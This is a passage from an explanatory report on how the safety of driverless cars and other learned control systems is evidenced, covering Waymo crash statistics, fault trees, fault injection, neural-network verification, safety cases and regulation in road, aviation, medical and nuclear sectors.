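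This decline does not occur if the system is simple enough that it may have no faults, since a faultless system would pass every test. A few failures can also prevent it, because they show that the tests can detect failures. A learned driving model is unlikely ever to be faultless, so its developers would do better to vary the conditions and check the test oracle than to repeat easy miles.

### The record of driverless fleets

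Driverless cars have now travelled far enough to settle some of these questions. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published rates imply roughly these totals:

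| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The numbers in the top rows are too large for chance to explain the difference. Even in the bottom row, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, or 15 per cent of the human figure. The improvement varies with the type of crash. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

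*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) made the same kind of comparison in a scientific journal when the total was 56.7 million miles. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an analysis of roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68 per cent lower for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). TechSpot calls the study independent, though Waymo's safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

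Results for single cities are less certain. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the IIHS result, but Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different distances and may count different crashes. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two such crashes over 8.6 million miles, with a 15 per cent chance of having none.

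### The disputed human benchmark

Waymo concedes that there is no perfect "apples-to-apples" comparison between its cars and human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are easy to obtain for human drivers but much harder to sort through for driverless cars. Most of the dispute is about which human crashes to count and which drivers to compare the cars with.

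Waymo has to report even minor contact, but people do not report all their crashes to the police. The company therefore raises the human injury rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74 per cent lower. For crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, the company makes no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers.

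The choice of streets matters more. Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company uses a statistical model to adjust its benchmarks for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and an error in that model could change the result considerably.

The average driver is also a low standard in some respects, since the average includes people who are drunk or exhausted. Suppose a sober, attentive driver in a modern car has half as many injury crashes as the average. If Waymo also dropped its correction for unreported crashes, the benchmark would fall to 1.28 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 48 per cent lower. The evidence that Waymo has fewer ordinary injuries is therefore strong. The difference in serious injuries would disappear only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

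Waymo's count leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. This matches the way police records count vehicles, but it excludes a collision between two other cars swerving around a stalled robotaxi, as well as any harm to patients whose ambulance is stuck behind one.

### Deaths and fleet-wide failures

Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries in a single category, so the comparison does not establish a death rate. Human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles at the US rate for 2013. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that the classical calculation requires, and a single death would raise that requirement to about 435 million.

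The national rate is also a poor comparison for these cars, because it includes rural roads and motorways. If the death rate on comparable city streets were half as high, the distance they would need to drive without a death would double to 550 million miles. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but it does not rule out a rare fault that kills when it occurs.

Mileage is even weaker evidence about failures that affect a whole fleet at once. Exposure to these failures is counted in years of fleet operation, however many cars the fleet contains. A company that has run a fleet for five years without such a failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that they occur less than 0.6 times a year (3 ÷ 5). Adding cars increases the number of people a failure could harm but does not strengthen the evidence.

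### Evidence after a software update

Mileage totals usually span many versions of the software. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity, and that the record before the repair contains no information about it. The cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the experience since the last change.

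Steady improvement doesn't prove that the latest version is reliable. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, the occasions when a test driver took over. The models were useful for planning tests, but even a model that had accurately predicted hundreds of earlier intervals between disengagements could fail to reveal a harmful change in the latest version until the next failure.

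A fleet of 4,000 cars, about the size of Waymo's in October, covers 18 million miles a month if each car drives 150 miles a day. At Waymo's present rate, it would have about 12 injury crashes in that time. If an update doubled the rate, the operator would probably notice the rise to about 24 within the month. But 18 million miles without a death would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the death rate is below 1 in 6 million miles, a limit about 15 times the human rate. An operator that updates its software every month can therefore detect a large rise in injuries but never drives enough miles on one version to learn much about deaths.

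Some of the old evidence can carry over if there are good reasons to believe the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how strong those reasons have to be. In their example, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
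| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80 per cent, the new version needs more driving than the old one did from scratch, because the old version started with a 90 per cent prior that it was a hundred times safer than people, while the new one starts only with a claim that it is probably no worse than the old. The same calculation applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

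Developers can raise this confidence by replaying recorded drives through the new version and comparing its decisions with the old version's. This works best for situations the recordings contain, and it depends on a simulator that responds realistically when the new version acts differently. Developers can also keep each change small, but this helps less in software than in mechanical engineering, where a small change to a trusted design usually has a small effect. A single altered line of code can change a program's behaviour completely, and retraining can alter every weight in a network.

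The most promising argument is that the safety claim rests on an unchanged monitor and fallback controller. But a clean record on the road still doesn't automatically carry over to a new model. Zhao and colleagues point out that a new model changes which failures the safety subsystem has to handle, so a monitor that always caught the old model's mistakes may miss a new kind.

### Functions called on rarely

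Testing is much more practical for a function that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. The exposure formula still applies, with the number of demands in place of hours and the probability of failure per demand in place of λ. According to Littlewood, it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

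If a plant needed its shutdown system once a year, 46,000 demands would take 46,000 years, but engineers can simulate them one after another. At ten minutes each, ten simulators can finish them in about a month. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the software of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system runs 100,000 lines of conventional code.

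Butler and Finelli show that the required test time depends strongly on how often the function must act. The table uses their limit of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and assumes each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs during operation | Expected test time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
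| 1 a month | 16 days |

The lower rows are optimistic, because functions that are seldom needed often take much longer to run, and someone has to check each answer. The simulated demands must also occur in the same proportions as real ones. The tests in the main evaluation of Sizewell B did not meet this condition. Experts agreed that the evidence as a whole supported a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that the designers had originally required. A review of the wider plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough.

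A simple backup can strengthen the claim further. Sizewell B also has a much simpler hard-wired protection system, and Littlewood considers what follows if such a backup might be free of design faults. Suppose the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the backup contains a fault. In the worst case, a faulty backup fails every time the main system does. If the backup's having a fault is independent of the main system's failures, both fail on at most

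10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

of demands, or one in a million. No feasible test would show this directly. The independence assumption is also more plausible here than between two complex programs, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

An automated car could use the same approach for its emergency stop. Engineers can simulate tens of thousands of stops by the fallback controller, with realistic speeds, road surfaces and faults. The monitor that decides when the controller should take over is harder to test, because it makes that decision many times a second for as long as the car is driving. The evidence for the monitor therefore has to meet the standard for continuous operation, even though emergency stops are rare.

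## Fault injection, formal proof and safety cases

A company that cannot drive enough miles to show that its cars rarely kill anyone has to argue for their safety partly from how they are built. Its engineers can look for ways the design could hurt someone, deliberately cause faults in parts of it, and prove what they can about the rest. This work seldom gives a failure rate as directly as driving on roads does, but the engineers can do much of it before exposing the public to any risk.

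### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, so their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. An OR gate joins failures that are each enough on their own, so their probabilities roughly add if they are small.

Suppose a learned model steers a driverless cart around a factory and sends it towards a person ten times a year. A detector should reject the dangerous command. If it doesn't, a fallback controller with its own lidar should brake, and if that fails too, a short-range sensor should trigger an emergency stop. Each defence fails on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together on one demand in a million (0.01³), and the cart injures someone once in 100,000 years.

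Now suppose all three defences share one power supply, which is dead on 1 demand in 10,000, while the motor runs from another. The tree gains a second branch, joined to the first by an OR gate:

0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101.

The cart now injures someone about once in 990 years. A detector ten times as reliable would increase this to only 999 years, but a separate battery for the emergency stop would help a great deal.

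| Design | Injuries per million demands | One injury in |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent defences | 1 | 100,000 years |
| All three on one power supply | 101 | 990 years |
| Emergency stop on its own battery | 2 | 50,000 years |
| Separate supplies, but the fallback acts only when the detector calls it | 199 | 500 years |

The last row resembles the Simplex architecture, in which the fallback controller acts only when the monitor triggers it. If either fails, neither can provide protection, so the fault tree needs an OR gate rather than an AND gate. Engineers could also fit a brake that needs power to stay released, so that losing the shared supply would stop the cart, much as a loss of power drops the control rods in a reactor.

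A fault tree contains only the failures that somebody thought of. It also needs a probability for each one, which is hard to supply for a learned model's mistakes.

### Unsafe commands without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for dangerous commands instead of broken components. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of what controls what, including the information each controller receives. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. For a robotaxi's command to pull over, the answers might be:

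| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The car does not give it when needed | It stays in the fast lane with failing sensors |
| The car gives it when it is dangerous | It pulls over with a person underneath |
| The timing or order is wrong | It changes lanes before checking the next lane |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | It stops halfway, across two lanes |

The second row describes the Cruise crash, in which no part had broken. The analysts then ask why the controller might give the command anyway, for instance because it has located the impact incorrectly. They can turn the answer into a requirement, such as Koopman's rule for moving after a collision.

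A careful engineer could also put "misclassifies the collision" in a fault tree. STPA makes it more likely that someone will consider this failure, but it provides no probabilities, so it makes sense to use both methods.

Both also depend on the analysts' imagination. The National Academies suggest having several teams write the requirements independently and treating good agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. This check is useful, but the programmers in the Knight and Leveson experiment also worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes.

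### How fault injection works

Engineers use fault injection to test a hazard analysis's predictions about what a fault will do. They can force the voltage on a chip's pin, expose the chip to radiation, or interrupt a program and change a value in its memory, as in the bit-flip experiments on neural networks. In simulation, they can also create faults that would be too dangerous to create on a road.

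An injected fault needs an exact description. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) defines each fault by the variable it changes, the size of the error, the condition that triggers it and how long it lasts. In one type, the estimated road curvature is off by 3 per cent when the car crosses a misleading patch on the road. The researchers combined three fault types with two starting positions and six driving scenarios, and ran each combination ten times, for 360 simulations.

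The usual measure of success is coverage, the share of faults that the system handles safely. If a computer develops a fault once in 10,000 hours and coverage is 99 per cent, the system fails to handle a fault safely once in a million hours, however many spares the computer has. Reducing that to once in 100 million hours takes 99.99 per cent coverage. Demonstrating that coverage with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 injected faults without a miss, by the same arithmetic as for failure-free driving.

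The injected faults also have to resemble the ones that occur in service. Suppose engineers inject 900 memory faults, all of which the system handles, and 100 timing faults, of which it handles 90. Measured coverage is 99 per cent. If the faults in service are half memory faults and half timing faults, true coverage is 95 per cent, and five times as many faults go unhandled. "Coverage" can also mean the share of possible faults or situations that the tests include, so a figure of 99 per cent means little without a definition.

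### A simulated crossing

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues changed what a simulated car's perception system reported to its controller. The car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other cars approached at up to 54 km/h. Over 18,356 runs, about half with injected faults, the collision rate rose from roughly 1 per cent without faults to roughly 4 per cent with them, and the odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high.

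| Injected fault | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected fault |
|---|---|
| Another car goes undetected | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is missing | 4.92 |
| All positions rotate by a fixed angle | 2.52 |
| A car appears that does not exist | 2.23 |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (could be chance) |

Individual faults had very different effects, which the averages don't show. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds to 7.23 times the baseline, but rotating them 25 degrees to the left had no significant effect. Engineers who tested only the left rotation would have concluded that the car tolerates a badly misaligned camera. A delay of 0.29 seconds also had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute the left-right difference to the layout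 of this junction and its traffic, so a junction with traffic from the other side could well reverse it.

The overall figure of 3.09 depends on which faults the researchers chose and how often they switched them on. Faults with a 1 or 5 per cent probability of being switched on did not significantly change the odds of a crash, while a 50 per cent probability raised the odds to 8.53 times the baseline. This is good evidence that the faults caused the extra crashes in this simulator.

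The study's other measure is harder to trust. Nascimento and colleagues report that permanent faults cut the average minimum distance to other cars by 1.73 metres, from a baseline of 8.62 metres. But by design, only about 18 per cent of the runs in the permanent-fault group contained an active fault. If the rest matched the baseline, the distance in the faulty runs would have had to fall by 9.5 metres. That is more than the baseline distance itself, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

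Even a flawless fault-injection experiment measures only what happens after a fault has occurred. Engineers also need to know how often each fault occurs on real roads before they can use the result in a fault tree.

### Proof for every input in a range

Testing checks one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover every input in a range. Suppose a tiny network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and outputs x minus the output of one neuron. The neuron outputs x − 0.5 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers want to prove that the network's output never exceeds 0.6.

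Splitting the problem into two cases proves that the output never exceeds 0.5 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs. When the neuron is off, the output equals the input x, which is at most 0.5. When the neuron is on, the output is x − (x − 0.5), which is exactly 0.5. A cruder bound, using only the facts that the input is at most 1 and the neuron's output is at least 0, shows only that the network's output is at most 1.

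Each neuron gives two cases, so 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Modern tools bound whole groups of cases at once and split a group only when its bounds are too loose.

The classic test for such tools is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its rules filled a very large lookup table, which engineers proposed replacing with 45 small neural networks of 300 neurons each. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, presented a tool that could analyse these prototype networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Some of the original checks took days, and some did not finish.

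Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on these questions and some harder tests.

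| Network | Parameters | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty depends on a network's design as well as its size. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than simple on-off neurons. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of images correctly. Tools had to determine whether changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1 part in 255 could change the answer. For VGG-16, the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image. The transformer test and the 200-class test excluded the easy cases, so their scores do not show the share of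 ordinary images that a tool can handle.

Networks that researchers trained specifically to be verifiable give a better guide to that share. One classified 83.5 per cent of small test images correctly. For 66 per cent of the test images, the tool could also prove that no brightness change of up to 2 parts in 255 per pixel would alter the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues conclude that scale and specification are both severe problems for directly verifying large foundation models, which can have billions of parameters.

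Verification tools can have bugs too. In a competition between such tools, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from one tool and 58 from another that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, on a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months mostly with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, had none. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other programs can check. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the chip in a car rounds numbers and can develop faults.

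### From the network to the world

Most ACAS Xu proofs concern a single answer, such as which turn the network advises in a given situation. Avoiding a collision depends on a whole sequence of answers and on how both aircraft move in between, so a proof about the network's answers does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the complete loop. They divided the possible situations into a grid and worked backwards from collisions to see whether the system could reach them. When they could not prove safety this way, they refined the grid until they found cases in which the original networks also allowed a collision, which years of proofs about individual network outputs had not ruled out.

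Formal proof establishes less about safety when a network processes camera images. ACAS Xu receives five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can state a requirement in terms of distance and direction. For an image classifier, the usual proof shows only that small changes to a picture leave the answer unchanged. This proof can succeed even if the network misses a lorry in the original picture, in which case the network also misses the lorry in all the slightly changed versions.

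One test in the competition is meant to bridge this gap by joining a network that generates an image of a car at a chosen distance to a second network that estimates the distance from the image. The tools can check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 cases and found a counterexample in 12. This is a more useful property to check, but the results apply to real roads only if the images include everything that matters there, such as glare and mud.

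In a monitored system, proof is therefore most valuable for the fallback controller and the switching rule, which are small and have requirements that engineers can write down. Even then, a proof about braking holds only if the measured distances are accurate.

### A safety case for the factory cart

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together in one argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, describe its three elements. A claim states something about the system, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is sufficient. A claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the people writing the case break it into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each one, and they must justify each step.

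For the factory cart with a separate battery for its emergency stop, the top claim could be that each cart injures someone less than once in 10,000 years. The fault tree gives once in 50,000 years, which leaves some room for error. The argument might rest on these claims:

| Claim | Evidence before use | What to monitor in use |
|---|---|---|
| The model endangers a person at most ten times a year | Trials in the factory | Dangerous commands, including those the detector missed |
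| The detector misses at most 1 dangerous command in 100 | Simulated demands and injected faults | Times the fallback or emergency stop had to act |
| The fallback controller brakes in time on 99 demands in 100 | Proof of the braking rule, tests with a loaded cart | Braking distances on the real floor |
| The emergency stop works on 99 demands in 100 | Repeated tests | Results of weekly tests |
| The defences share no cause of failure except the known power supply | Inspection of wiring and software | Near misses in which two defences failed together |

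The last column matters because some assumptions cannot be tested in advance. For example, the National Academies point out that the measured accuracy of a detector for unfamiliar objects holds only if those in the test are representative of the ones that appear later.

Monitoring can show that the safety case is wrong before anyone gets hurt. If the logs contain 100 dangerous commands a year instead of ten, the estimated risk rises to one injury in 5,000 years and the top claim no longer holds. If the assumptions are right, the detector and fallback would fail together about once in five years across a fleet of 100 carts. Two such near misses in one year would have only about a 2 per cent chance of happening, so the factory should look for a shared cause if they occur.

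### Confirmation bias

Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to show that a machine is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She argues that engineers should concentrate on looking for ways the system could be unsafe.

The best-known example involved no AI. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and broke up, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that its safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

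Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accept that the danger is real. Their answer, Assurance 2.0, requires a safety case's authors to look for reasons the case might be wrong, called defeaters, and record them in the case. Some defeaters contradict a claim, such as a video of the cart's emergency stop failing. Others weaken the support for a claim without disproving it, such as the fact that every braking test used an empty cart. The authors must then repeat the tests with a load or make a weaker claim.

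Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias, missing hazards and insufficient testing among the doubts to consider. They also suggest writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim, and they invited outside experts to workshops to look for defeaters in the team's own templates. They describe calculating combined confidence as a research topic and expect many decisions to rest on judgement.

Their reply answers the objection only if somebody takes the doubts seriously. A team under pressure to deliver can record a defeater and dismiss it in one sentence, and the people who assumed that the Nimrod was safe might have done the same. The counter-case should therefore come from engineers who did not build the system, and they need access to its test data and the authority to delay its release.

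## What regulators and standards require before deployment

A safety case review has the most effect when the reviewer can refuse permission to deploy. Public authorities in aviation, medicine and nuclear power have that power and use it before a product goes into service. The US federal regulator for road vehicles mostly acts after cars are on the road, though California now requires evidence before deployment.

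| | Evidence before use | Who judges it | Required response to a failure | After a design change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, UN regulation | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests | National approval authority | Fall back to a condition of reduced risk | Maker notifies the authority, which may want new tests |
| Cars, US federal rules | Maker's own certificate that the vehicle meets the standards | The maker, then the regulator if problems appear | No standard specific to automated driving | Recall if the change proves defective |
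| Cars, California | Test miles and a safety case | Department of Motor Vehicles | Come to a complete stop if nobody takes over | New approval for seven kinds of change |
| Airliners | Analysis and development records, stricter where failure would do more harm | Aviation authority | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | Approval for major changes |
| Automated insulin dosing, US | Clinical data, user studies, tests of lost connections | FDA | Keep treatment safe when a connection drops | New review, unless an approved plan covers the change |
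| Reactor protection, US | Analysis and tests of the whole protection system | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Fail into a safe state | Prior approval if risk rises more than minimally |

### Four standards for cars

Four industry documents cover most of the engineering of an automated car, and US federal law requires none of them. ISO 26262, now in its 2018 edition, deals with faults in electronics and software. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. In a car without a driver, the third factor can't lower the grade, so the same fault may deserve a stricter one.

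ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as glare from low sun in a working camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for learned components, including how to choose training data, such as images that would teach a network to detect a lorry in that glare. A PAS is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must eventually turn into a full standard or withdraw.

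UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case covering the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and remote staff, and for an independent assessment. Philip Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, was its principal author. The standard lists the topics the safety case must address but sets no numerical pass mark. A company can therefore follow all four documents and still have to decide what level of safety is enough.

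### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum's members voted on identical rules under two treaties, and the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain supported them. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes an official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027.

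Under the older treaty, a national authority approves each type of vehicle and the other members recognise its decision. The United States and China belong only to the newer treaty, which requires a country that voted for a regulation to consider adopting it, but does not require the country to adopt it. The vote therefore does not yet change what an American robotaxi company has to prove.

*ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, reports that the draft rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on a track and on real roads, submit a safety case, and keep monitoring the vehicles in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained in March that the drafts rely on these processes more than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits learned models because a developer could train a car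 to pass a fixed test without making it safer in other situations.

The draft global regulation also leaves more to the approving authority's judgement. Its benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is a stricter standard than the average driver, but nobody publishes crash rates for careful drivers alone. In September, the forum's experts were still reviewing guidance on interpreting the rules, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the regulations as a starting point in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but cautioned against treating them as final proof that the technology works.

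Some requirements are precise. Late amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs describe the fallback to a "mitigated risk condition" and set limits on deceleration. They also require images to be recorded from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the impact in the Cruise crash had triggered such a recording, it would have shown most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the robotaxi's final stop.

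### Federal practice in the United States

US vehicle standards assume a human driver. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, evaluates automated vehicles through investigations and recalls and has finalised only one rule on the technology. NHTSA also encourages companies to submit voluntary safety self-assessments. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, reports that NHTSA neither approves nor comments on these assessments and that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions.

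Most current federal proposals would remove obstacles to deployment. *US regulator proposes ending manual brake rules for driverless vehicles* (Vimal, 2026) describes one that would drop the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles built only for driverless use. NHTSA has also planned changes to the standards for gear selectors, windscreen wipers and lamps. These changes are sensible for a car with no driver's seat, but they do not test how well the software drives.

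The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have created a federal framework, but a House committee left it out of its transport bill. That bill does require safety cases for automated lorries (Eno Center for Transportation, *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027 must be reintroduced.

The federal approach allows useful systems to be deployed before anyone knows how to write a test for them, but the evidence for a recall often consists of injuries.

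### California's safety case

Under rules adopted in April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles requires a company to test its autonomous vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. Each phase must cover 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy lorry.

These distances are too short to show that a system is safe, though they can expose an unsafe one. By the exposure formula, 100,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the injury-crash rate is below 30 per million miles. That limit is about eight times Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, and an average human driver would have a 69 per cent chance of covering the same distance without an injury crash.

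Approval therefore depends mostly on the safety case, which must address at least 14 areas. Covington explains that the department will judge its substance and may bring in outside experts. To approve deployment, the department must find that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define.

A January draft from California DMV (2026) would require a company to describe how it responds to incidents and how it tests those plans, for example in rehearsals. The company would also have to summarise its remote assistants' response times, state the average and maximum delay in their data link, and describe how it tested the system with those delays. Response times from an ordinary day would be a poor guide to those in a blackout, so a careful reviewer should ask for both.

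The rules also require reports of immobilised vehicles. The draft defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. By this definition, fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would count, because the cars in the other stops eventually drove on by themselves.

### The review of Waymo's passenger safety plan

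Robotaxi companies in California need approval from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers, and requires a plan for protecting them.

The department approved a large expansion of Waymo's service area on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Waymo submitted its updated passenger safety plan in January. It also records a protest from San Diego's public transport agency, which said stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks and cited the blackout as an example.

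In May the Commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. The company described its incident response teams, its operational measures and how it communicates with passengers. The staff found the answer responsive and approved the plan on 14 August. They rejected the San Diego protest as outside the scope of the review, because safe operation on public roads is the department's responsibility and broader policy belongs in a separate rulemaking.

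The staff seem to have kept to their narrow mandate. But the department had decided before the blackout exposed the problem, and the Commission then checked whether the plan was complete. Neither decision addressed San Diego's question of whether hundreds of cars could stay off the tracks when the traffic lights fail. The department can still restrict the fleet under its new rules, but cars may already be on the tracks by then.

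### Aviation

Certification rules for large aircraft require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. A learned model therefore cannot be the only thing that keeps an airliner from crashing, even if it has an excellent test record. The software standard DO-178C also sets five levels of rigour, with the strictest for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine-learning systems in 2024 and published its first proposed rules in November 2025. The guidance covers systems that assist a human crew or work alongside one, and leaves more independent systems for later. It also excludes models that keep learning in service, so the model used in flight is the same one the authority examined.

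The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard (ARP6983 in the United States, ED-324 in Europe) for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI. Grosvenor and colleagues, whose paper covers events up to September 2026, still list it as in development. They find that the aviation documents place a learned component under an independent monitor, hard limits and human supervision. They sell a system built this way, so they may see more agreement among the documents than there is, and they acknowledge that concept papers, roadmaps and an unfinished standard are not a single certification regime.

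In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration followed the same pattern when it introduced an AI system for managing airspace. The system supplements existing tools, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Neural networks in flight controls still have no settled approval process.

### Automated insulin dosing

The FDA has separate requirements, called special controls, for the glucose sensor, the insulin pump and the dosing algorithm, so that patients can combine products from different companies. Most of these algorithms are conventional software rather than machine learning, but the same requirements apply to both.

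When the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the FDA requires the maker to show with 95 per cent confidence that more than 99 per cent of readings are within 40 per cent of the blood value. A reading of 110 when the true value is 220 is 50 per cent too low, so it falls outside this limit. About 300 independent readings without a miss would be enough evidence, compared with the billions of hours needed for an aviation target. But the study examines sensors made before approval, so it could not have caught a later defect on one production line, like the one behind the FreeStyle Libre 3 recall.

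The algorithm's maker must provide clinical data and a study showing that patients can use it safely. It must also show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump drops out and when it returns. This is the clearest requirement for a reduced mode in any of these sectors. It also covers the return to full automation, when several of the insulin problems described earlier arose.

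### Nuclear plants and industrial control

US design criteria for nuclear plants from 1971 call for a protection system that fails into a safe state when it loses power or becomes disconnected. The system must also be separate enough from the plant's ordinary controls that it still works if they develop a fault. After both breakers meant to shut down a reactor at the Salem plant stuck in 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required additional equipment that works differently from the main trip system.

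These rules favour simple protection that always responds to the same input in the same way. An engineer can list the conditions that should trip the reactor and test each one. A learned model might detect some accidents earlier, but it would have to be as predictable as a pressure switch to replace this protection.

Regulators are more open to AI outside the protection system. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the Commission said in a 2024 assessment that it expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. The assessment lists unfamiliar data, rare inputs, opacity and the lack of a test oracle among the problems with learned models. In Part 57, its proposed rule for microreactors, the Commission anticipates autonomous operation, but this does not mean a neural network may decide when to shut down a reactor.

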